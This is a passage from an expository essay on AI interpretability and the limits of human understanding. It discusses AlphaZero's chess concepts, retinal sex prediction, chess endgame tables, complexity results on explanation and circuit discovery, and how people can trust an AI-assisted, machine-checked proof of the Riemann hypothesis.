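The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier, or the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

If the grandmasters learned anything, they learned it from examples, much as an apprentice does. The researchers say it isn't clear what the puzzles for a concept have in common, and they doubt that their descriptions fully capture the concept. The players may have gained some of AlphaZero's know-how without anyone being able to state it.

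### Reading a patient's sex from the eye

People did recover something they could state from models trained on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from these photographs, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Eye doctors hadn't known this was possible. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that they do no better than chance at the same task.

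Suspicion was reasonable at first, because nobody had yet replicated the result, as Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. Then Korot and colleagues, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large British medical collection, and it scored 0.93. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, it was right 78.6 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 85.4 percent for healthy eyes but 69.4 percent for eyes with disease in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of sharp vision, so it seemed to rely partly on that area. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, results from another team's network pointed to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

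Knowing which parts of an image influenced a network doesn't reveal what it detected there. In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina, studied images that highlighted what had influenced it, and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. They found nine of these in a separate set of photographs, and five of the nine again in another. On average, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points. The vessels covered more of the upper quadrant on the temple side, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

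The team then taught these five signs to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance, or than a group of 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they did significantly better. The signs are facts about eyes whether or not the network relies on them, so the ophthalmologists' improvement neither required a complete account of the network nor provides one. To find out how much the network relies on the signs, someone would have to remove them from the photographs and see how much of its accuracy remained.

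### Why these cases and not others

Barez and colleagues propose five standards for an account of a network. It should be accurate about how much the important parts affect the output, cover most of the behaviour in question, stay much the same when someone repeats the analysis, hold up in experiments that change the network, and make sense to people. The account of the addition network does well on nearly all of these. Circuit tracing has met some of them for selected questions, but it covers too little of what a language model does, and its features come from a second network that may turn out differently if trained again.

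The addition network was easier to study than a chatbot. Researchers could run every possible sum and knew every right answer. The network's method also used mathematics that people had known for centuries, so once researchers noticed the waves, they could compare them with existing formulas. With a chatbot, nobody can run every possible conversation or say in advance what a complete explanation of why it chose a particular word would look like.

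Existing ideas helped in the other successful cases too. People already had words for "Texas" and "blood vessel", and researchers could check them by swapping a feature or measuring more eyes. The grandmasters had no such words, but years of practice had made them good at picking up a pattern from a handful of positions. The researchers who studied race in X-rays, however, could only test clues that somebody had thought of, and in 2022 none of those was enough to explain what the networks could do.

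## Whether some learned knowledge is beyond human understanding

In 2022 nobody could say what the networks that detected race in X-rays were responding to, and a few years later researchers had part of the answer. Likewise, people don't yet understand much of what models have learned. A stronger claim is that people could understand some of it only with more time and effort than anyone will put in. The strongest claim is that no human could ever understand it, however much time and help they had. Humphreys's term "essential opacity" can cover both of the stronger claims, depending on how strictly one takes "impossible". The distinction matters because people often argue that understanding AI is impossible, using evidence that shows only that it would take a lot of time and effort.

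### The human window

Donald Michie, a British computer scientist, used chess endgames to study this problem. An endgame has so few pieces that a computer can work out perfect play in full, which lets researchers compare the computer's results with what people can understand.

A program can play an endgame perfectly in two ways. It can contain little more than the rules and search through every line of play, or it can store the best move for every position in a huge table. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, call the search too "deep" for people, because its full reasoning may run to millions of positions. They call the table too "shallow", because it gives a move without a reason. The *human window* is the narrow band between these extremes where a person can manage both the calculation and the memory required. They estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term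 memory and make 18 simple mental discriminations a second.

*From Chinese Room to Human Window*, a later account by van Emden and Vellino, explains the philosophy of the idea more clearly. A person can understand the search program but can't carry it out. The table can be used by anyone, like a telephone directory, but nobody can understand it. A program is in the human window if people can both understand it and carry it out. For example, a program might divide the endgame into stages, such as first driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only a few moves ahead within each stage. Michie thought researchers should find out, task by task, whether such a window exists.

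His best-known evidence comes from the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen should nearly always win, and chess masters can ordinarily do so against any human opponent. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the best move for all four million or so positions and brought the table to a conference in Toronto in 1977. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to beat it from winning positions and repeatedly failed. Players learn never to separate the king from the rook in this endgame, but the table's moves often separated them, each time because a narrow line of play prolonged the defence. The masters wanted to know the idea behind these moves, but Thompson had only the table and couldn't tell them.

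This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the masters had only just encountered the problem. Soon afterwards the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet Thompson that he could win the same endgame. He failed at first, but after studying he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, the last the rules allowed. The table's defence was hard to understand, but a strong player could learn enough in a few weeks to beat it.

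Michie then looked for something harder. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe what they call ultra-complex domains, in which even experts have no effective concepts and can't construct any. One candidate was the chess endgame of two bishops against a knight, with a table of about 121 million positions. John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied it but only partly mastered it. They moved on to two bishops against a queen and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one long winning line into phases. Three replied, and all three asked them to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others were awed by the difficulty, though those grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying.

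Even partial mastery can be useful. *A Database as a Second* describes a game at the 1992 Linares tournament that Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned in a position that could lead to two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that endgame and won. People have also produced readable rules for some difficult endgames. In his thesis, Shapiro had experts break a problem into parts and supply examples for each part. A program then generated rules from the examples. These rules were understandable and correctly classified positions that players of international master standard would find difficult. Earlier programs that worked from examples without this structure had produced opaque rules.

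Computers have since completed the tables for all endgames with up to seven pieces, some of which contain forced wins more than 500 moves long. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé said a grandmaster would play these no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. These long wins are the best candidates for knowledge that people can't understand, because the only explanation for why a move is best may be that every other move takes longer. Each position is still easy to describe, and a person could check any single line of play. But nobody has ruled out that the moves could be explained by good concepts that people haven't thought of.

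Michie's practical worry was machines that people have to supervise. Van Emden and Vellino retell the case of Hoogovens, a Dutch steel company that put a rolling mill under computer control in the 1970s, with human operators standing by. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing and were tempted to step in when it was working well. Once they had learned to leave it alone, they also failed to step in when they should have.

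### Counting the short explanations

A mathematical argument seems to show that most functions a computer could learn have no explanation short enough to read. There are only 2^*k* strings of *k* bits, so explanations of that length can identify at most 2^*k* functions.

A program that takes 20 yes-or-no answers about a patient and returns a yes-or-no diagnosis must handle 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers. It can return yes or no for each, so there are 2^1,048,576 different programs of this kind. A page of 500 words takes about 24,000 bits, so at most one in 2^1,024,576 of these programs has an exact one-page explanation. The rest need longer ones, and for nearly all of them an exact explanation can't be much shorter than the complete list of diagnoses.

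This is correct, but trained models aren't typical functions. In nearly all of those programs, you can't infer the diagnosis for one combination from the diagnosis for another, so nobody could learn them from a sample of patients. A model that does well on new cases must have found some regularity. The rules of chess plus its learning algorithm are a short, exact description of AlphaZero, and Thompson's table has one too. But neither description helps anyone understand the moves, so a short description isn't enough for understanding.

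Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, tie the counting idea to how well a model performs. They prove that a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness can't all go together. An explanation is completely faithful, in their sense, if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities as precisely as anyone likes. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

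|*e*| + log₂ 1/*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≥ *C*(*y* | *x*)

Here |*e*| is the length of the explanation in bits, *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to answer *y* when asked *x*, and *C*(*y* | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that turns *x* into *y*. If the model is nearly certain of the right answer, the middle term is close to zero, so the explanation must be about as long as that shortest program.

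This requires little if *x* is one question, because a program can simply print the answer, but it requires more if *x* is a long list of questions. Suppose a model has perfectly learned 47 bits of random detail about each of a million invented people, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. If coin flips determined the details, they almost certainly can't be compressed much, because, as Finzi and colleagues explain, fewer than one in 2^*c* random strings can be shortened by *c* bits or more. A completely faithful explanation of the model therefore needs about 47 million bits, or roughly a million words.

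But this explanation would mostly be a directory of the million people. A telephone directory is too long to memorise, but it isn't beyond human understanding. To show that a model is hard to understand, one would have to show that its length comes from something other than a long list of simple entries, and the inequality doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of length.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves a related result, that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs, this follows almost from the definition, because an explanation that was always right would produce the same outputs as the model and so couldn't be simpler. These errors may also be harmless. Suzuki and Wang leave open how short a nearly faithful explanation could be, and they recommend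 explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

### What nobody can prove about a model

The measure used in these arguments, the length of the shortest program, makes pessimism hard to establish. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check, has a limit *L* such that it can't prove of any particular string that the shortest program producing it is longer than *L* bits. Yet all but finitely many strings do require a program longer than that.

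The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a system could prove that some string has no description shorter than a billion bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this for any string, and print that string. The program would need only the rules of the system, a search procedure and the number one billion, which might take a few kilobytes. The program would therefore be a description of the string much shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts what the system proved.

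A trained model is a string of bits, so the theorem applies to it. With the standard axioms of mathematics, *L* is probably no more than tens of thousands of bits, or a few pages of text. No one will ever prove from those axioms that a particular language model has no description longer than *L* but far shorter than its parameter file. Someone might, however, prove that such a description exists by finding one.

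Chaitin's theorem doesn't make short descriptions any more likely. We can still be almost certain that a list of coin flips has none, because the flips are random. Suzuki and Wang face the same difficulty with the environment. They admit that there's little hope of computing its complexity, and that they are hypothesizing when they say it is too complex for a short program. They support the hypothesis by noting that text generation failed before large models, which is reasonable evidence but much weaker than a proof.

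### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a short explanation of a network exists, it might take too long to find. Interpretability researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask how much computation finding a circuit requires.

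One version of the problem is to find at most *u* units in a network that produce its output for a given input when all the other units are removed. Trying every subset is impractical, since even 100 units have about 10³⁰ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method that worked for every network would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, including many that people have tried to solve quickly for decades. ("Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) They also find that many versions stay hard even when the network has few layers or when an approximate answer would do.

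The results concern the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of most language models. They mean that no fast method works on every network, but the networks where a method fails may be peculiar ones that training never produces. Nanda and colleagues found a working account of their addition network without solving the general problem. Adolfi and colleagues defend the worst case as a starting point because little is known about which assumptions would be safe. They also think experimental failures suggest that real networks are at least as hard.

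They also found easier questions that are still worth asking. One is how to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which is enough to produce the behaviour and contains at least one unit it can't do without, though it may also contain useless ones. A researcher can put the units in any order and imagine removing them one by one. Because the full network works and the empty one doesn't, some removal must break it. By repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range, the researcher can find such a removal among 1,000 units in about ten tests. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also aims for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

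An older paper, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), shows that a related problem, finding the smallest "degenerate circuit", belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still. It also shows that even a rough approximation is as hard. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that earlier work of this sort treated biological networks as abstract graphs, and they think it can't tell us much about finding circuits in artificial ones.

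Results about hardness usually depend on unproved assumptions, and a computer-checked proof has recently shown that one of the most popular is false. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of many variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three variables. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Hardness and The Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Temper, 2025) explains that researchers used it to prove statements of the form "if the hypothesis is true, nobody can solve this problem in less than a certain time". In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by finding a faster algorithm. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa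 Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

The main results about circuits still hold. NP-hardness is a relation between problems and doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It makes circuit finding slow only if P ≠ NP, that is, if some problems with quickly checkable answers have no fast solution, which is still an open question. The finding that shallow networks don't help relies on a different conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this conjecture, so refuting the hypothesis removes one argument for the conjecture but doesn't disprove it. Nor did the refutation make circuits easier to find. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) notes that Anthropic's paper explicitly makes no claim about solving such formulas in practice.

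Even if all the conjectures hold, they limit computers and any other finite minds just as much as people. They suggest that some accounts of networks would take too much computation to find, but a person might still be able to understand such an account if somebody came across it by luck.

### Accurate or comprehensible

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued since 2019 that advanced AI is both unexplainable and incomprehensible. His argument about explanation runs roughly like this:

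1. A fully accurate explanation of a decision includes everything that contributed to it.
2. In a large network, too many things contribute for any person to take in.
3. An explanation that a person can take in therefore leaves something out, so it isn't fully accurate.

The premise that an accurate explanation must be complete is weak. "The pipe burst because the water in it froze" is accurate, although it leaves out the position of every water molecule. Including the positions would make the explanation longer and, for most purposes, worse. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer "Austin" depended on a feature for Texas, whatever else was happening in the model. In the addition network, the parts that Nanda and colleagues left out of their explanation made the network's answers slightly worse.

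Yampolskiy's argument is stronger when the omitted details might matter. An engineer who must rule out a rare, dangerous failure can't rely on a description of what the model usually does, because the failure may depend on what the description leaves out. This is a reason to doubt a particular guarantee, but it doesn't show that people are unable to understand the model.

He also argues that because people of ordinary ability struggle with ideas that brilliant people find easy, a system far more intelligent than any human may have ideas that no human can follow. The limits of animal learning give this argument some support. Noam Chomsky has pointed out that a rat can't learn to run a maze that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, however long it trains. People may be just as unable to grasp some ideas, and if so, they would be unaware of it.

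### The case that people can understand anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that human beings are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone could explain. He starts from the fact that computers are universal, meaning that a simple one with enough time and memory can run any program that a more powerful one can. Human brains can follow any such program too, and people can extend their memory and speed with paper and computers. On this view, another species or an AI might think faster or remember more, but it couldn't have an explanation that people are unable to understand.

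History partly supports Deutsch. People evolved to find food and get along with one another, and some of them now understand quantum mechanics. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a small recent example. It began as the work of a machine, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Still, past successes can't settle the question, because nobody can list the ideas that people have failed to have.

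The main difficulty is the step from following a program to understanding it. Someone who did a language model's arithmetic by hand would be following its program but might understand nothing. Deutsch could reply that the arithmetic isn't an explanation, and that if the model contains one, people can find it and express it in a better form. He could also say that the longest chess endgames have no further explanation for people to miss. A creature able to hold a million positions in mind at once might disagree, and see a plan where people see a list. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that would be a new kind of understanding or just more memory. Either way, Deutsch's argument doesn't address how long understanding would take, because it allows people unlimited time.

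John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offers a more specific reason for optimism, which he calls the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room can learn almost nothing about them except summaries such as temperature and pressure, because the details are lost over distance. Wentworth proposes that much of the world is like this, that the useful summaries are mostly concepts people already have, and that many kinds of minds would learn roughly the same ones. If so, a model trained on data about the world should contain concepts such as "tree" in a form that people could recognise.

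Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) proved a version of this for idealised learners that make the same predictions about the same data. Suppose an orchard has many thermometers. The temperature of the night air is a good summary of their readings if knowing it means that one reading no longer helps you predict another, and if you could still work it out with any one thermometer missing. When one learner's concept meets both conditions, it can be recovered from any concepts that another learner uses to account for the readings in the same way. The theorem shows that concepts of this kind can be translated, but it gives no reason to think that every concept a model uses is of this kind, and a table of chess endgames may contain very few.

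### Do networks agree with one another?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT claimed that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they improve. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In their view, images and text are different shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover it.

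Huh and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 pictures and their captions. For each pair, they listed the ten pictures that a vision network treated as most similar to the picture and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to the caption. They then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models agreed more with the vision network, even though they had learned only from text. The highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance would produce 0.01. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether this was strong agreement, with the gap due to noise, or poor agreement.

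In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell tested a stronger version. They trained a system to translate between two models' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers some models use to represent a text's meaning, without showing it the same text in both. The translations scored up to 0.92 for similarity to the correct embeddings, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. This would hardly be possible if the two models organised meanings in unrelated ways, although all the models had learned from similar text.

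Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026), however, showed that common measures of similarity between networks rise as the networks get bigger, even if the networks have nothing in common. When they corrected for this by comparing the scores with those for shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still placed the same items close together. Two networks may therefore both place wolves near dogs but arrange the animal kingdom as a whole quite differently.

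This agreement helps interpretability, because a method that works on one model is more likely to work on another. But networks can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Images altered to fool one network often fool others too, which Ilyas and colleagues attributed to different networks learning the same faint patterns that people can't see. Networks could therefore converge on a representation of the world that includes much that no human recognises.

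### Clearer, then stranger

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, has a conjecture that is compatible with both views. Evan Hubinger described it in 2019 as a curve showing how easy models are to understand as they get stronger. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand because they contain so little. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they have the beginnings of useful concepts but can't represent them properly. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisp and familiar, so the models get easier to understand again. Beyond that, they find better concepts than people have, and these become increasingly alien.

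The evidence for the rise in the middle is not encouraging. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures that strongly activated a unit in a vision network and asked them to pick out other pictures that would do the same. Across the nine networks they compared, people found none of the modern ones easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The test covers only single units, so a network with clear concepts could still do badly if it spread each concept over many units.

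Thomas Fel and colleagues (2022) found suggestive evidence for the decline at the end. They compared the parts of a picture that 84 networks relied on to recognise an object with records of the parts people rely on. Among the most accurate networks, the overlap with people shrank as accuracy rose. Training that rewarded networks for relying on the same parts as people increased the overlap and also made the networks more accurate. So at least some of the difference came from how developers had trained the networks, and wasn't necessary for better performance.

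AlphaZero plays far better than any human, which makes it a better test of whether superhuman systems learn concepts that are alien to people. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all the candidate concepts they found in it because they couldn't teach them to a weaker version. Some of those may have been real ideas that were too strange to teach, and others may have been accidents of the search. The study doesn't show which were which, and the grandmasters saw only concepts that the weaker version had been able to learn.

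## Whether people can know what they cannot follow

The grandmasters wanted to learn AlphaZero's ideas, but people often want only a correct answer from a machine. They still have to know that the answer is correct. Mathematics now offers an unusually clear case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859, and many mathematicians considered it the most important in their subject. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and didn't write the argument out in a paper.

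### A proof that nobody has read through

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some that mathematicians already understood, lie on one line. The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from what one would expect. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*. Below a trillion, the estimate is 38,263 too high, out of about 37.6 billion primes. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 up the error is less than

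√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

which is about 1.1 million when *x* is a trillion. Counting primes could never have established this limit, because there is always a larger *x* to check. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". All of these now hold without the "if".

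The day after the release, the people who develop and use Lean announced that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses it to formalise mathematics, endorsed the joint statement. The full text, which appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), gives four grounds for confidence:

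1. Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean users share, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors and got the same result.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several independently written programs checked the proof and accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

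Claude and Lean are very different kinds of program, so having Lean check Claude's work is not circular. Lean's small *kernel* compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any step that breaks them, whoever or whatever wrote it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that an independent kernel went through 1,484,729 definitions, lemmas and other items and found no errors. Alpöge's five main theorems, which are the Riemann hypothesis and four more general statements, depend on these items.

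Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that anyone who accepts the result still has to assume that the kernels are correct and that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts checked the meaning by reading the definitions. So people had to understand the few lines that state the theorem, but not the millions that prove it.

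Alpöge doesn't fully understand those lines either. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his announcement, in which he said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version as 60,000 pages, which would take a person years to read. Several news outlets repeated Alpöge's claim that it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he later admitted was a joke.

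Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines, meant for people to read, and one of about 76,000. Outside volunteers had already tried deleting everything the proof didn't use, but this removed only about 8 percent. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it, packed it up again, and replaced some parts with entirely new arguments. Rubinstein's checks of the 76,000-line version found no errors. But Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and no mathematician had read either version through.

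Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises an interview, given before the proof appeared, in which Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distinguished two reasons people may fail to understand a proof. Either nobody has explained it well, or it is too complicated to read in a lifetime. At ten seconds a line for eight hours a day, 17 million lines would take 16 years to read, and 76,000 would take less than a month. Understanding the lines would take much longer, but poor explanation now looks like a bigger obstacle than length.

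The outline is already fairly clear, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) condenses it to three steps. First, the proof constructs certain sums over the primes and shows that they never rise much above √*x* in certain long ranges of *x*. Second, a zero to the right of the line would push such a sum higher, so there are no zeros there. Third, zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so there are none on the left either.

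The hard part is explaining why the sums stay so low. Rubinstein's 265-page guide traces this bound back to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) derives the theorem briefly but also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, go through the proof step by step, but Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI wrote much of them and that nobody has independently reviewed either in full.

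Many mathematicians are unhappy with a theorem they can't explain. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal proof, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Understanding AI reports that the proof is too long and rough for mathematicians to judge yet whether it contains ideas that would help with other problems.

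On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians can read Masullo's draft, but at the end of November they were still checking whether it was correct. They knew within a day or two that Alpöge's proof was correct, though none of them could explain it.

### The four-colour theorem

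Mathematicians and philosophers had a similar argument fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They began by supposing that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest of these. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, a computer then established that a smaller map would also need five colours, so the original map could not have been the smallest. The computer took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could check all its work by hand.

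In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts this as a proof has changed what the word means. He thought a proof should be convincing, possible to formalise, and *surveyable* (a person can go through all of it). Nobody could survey the computer's part. People believed it because they trusted the machine, having learned from physics, engineering and experience that such machines are reliable. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on an experiment. If so, people don't know the theorem *a priori* (independently of experience), the way they know that 7 + 5 = 12.

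Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Simon, a mathematical genius on Mars. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way and earns everyone's trust. He then starts announcing results whose proofs he says are too long to write down, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. In Tymoczko's view, appealing to a computer has the same logical form, though people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

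Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being surveyable isn't part of what makes something a proof. People need to survey a proof only to check that it is one, and they may find other ways to check. In 1998 Tyler Burge argued that people can even gain a priori knowledge from a computer, much as they can from a colleague who tells them about a theorem. Georges Gonthier removed most of the practical doubt about the four-colour theorem in 2005, when he announced that he had formalised the entire proof and a proof checker had accepted it.

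Claude resembles Simon more than Appel and Haken's program does, because Appel and Haken knew what their program did at each step and why, whereas nobody knows in detail how Claude finds a proof. In 2024, Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argued that people can learn the four-colour theorem from the computer because the program only repeats, many times over, steps of reasoning that people use. A neural network doesn't work like that, they said, so people can't gain mathematical knowledge merely because a network outputs the claim that a theorem is true. But if people connect the network to a checker that automates the way they check proofs, they can know the theorem a priori, even if the network is opaque and the proof is too long to survey. Alpöge's proof, which came two years later, fits this description almost exactly.

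Tymoczko would probably have disputed the words "a priori". The joint statement on Alpöge's proof resembles a report on a physics experiment, since part of its case is that dozens of people repeated the procedure and got the same result. Duede and Davey could answer that someone who does a long multiplication on paper also relies on her memory and on the ink staying in place, and most philosophers would still call her knowledge a priori. The dispute is about what kind of knowledge this is, but on either view people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they probably have better evidence for it than for most long proofs that only people have checked.

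Duede has since argued, with Silvia De Toffoli in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that something important is still missing. They explain that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives a reader reasons that don't depend on anyone's word, and in principle she can check all of it herself. Proofs have also usually contained ideas that she can understand, pass on and use elsewhere.

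Lean preserves some of this independence. An ordinary computer with 12 cores can rebuild the 76,000-line version in an hour or two, so a sceptic needs to trust only a checker, which she could write herself, rather than Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. But running it would teach her nothing about prime numbers except that the theorem is true. Mathematicians also can't be sure that a good explanation will follow. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, says that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof.

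### Relying on a record

Few models give answers that people can check thoroughly. If a model answers that 8,051 equals 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers. But when a model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors can't calculate at the time whether it is right. They can only look at how often the model has been right before.

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek argued that such evidence can be enough. They call their view *computational reliabilism*. They accept Humphreys's claim that many computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, but hold that a person is still justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process. They list four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

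- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements;
- checks that the results don't depend too much on particular assumptions;
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- the judgement of experts.

This view was originally about simulations, but people have since applied it to machine learning. It concerns whether a model's user knows something, regardless of what one thinks about the model itself. The user is in a better position than BonJour's clairvoyant, who had no evidence that his method worked.

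The main objection is that a model's track record may be a poor guide to how it will perform in new conditions. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 random cases, its user can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, but only for cases from the same source.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were using. Its developer, Epic Systems, had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.63 on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays.

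Durán and Formanek could fairly reply that nobody had shown the model to be reliable in Michigan, so their view never justified relying on it there. But then users have to know which differences between hospitals matter, and with an opaque model they often can't tell. Doctors could foresee the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma because they knew why those patients had survived, and they could not have foreseen it from the model's track record alone.

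Someone might object that this standard is too high, because people constantly rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point in 1985. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom had the time or the expertise to do the whole experiment alone. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group. Frické's idea of public knowledge allows for the second possibility.

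Hardwig's argument shows that a person can know something without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. A patient who trusts her doctor has grounds to believe that the doctor has good reasons. She can ask another doctor, and good doctors admit when a question is outside their field. But the user of a sepsis model may have grounds to believe only that it has usually been right. Trusting the Riemann proof is more like trusting the doctor, because the reasons are in the file and other people can examine any part of them.

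### From the end of theory to alien knowledge

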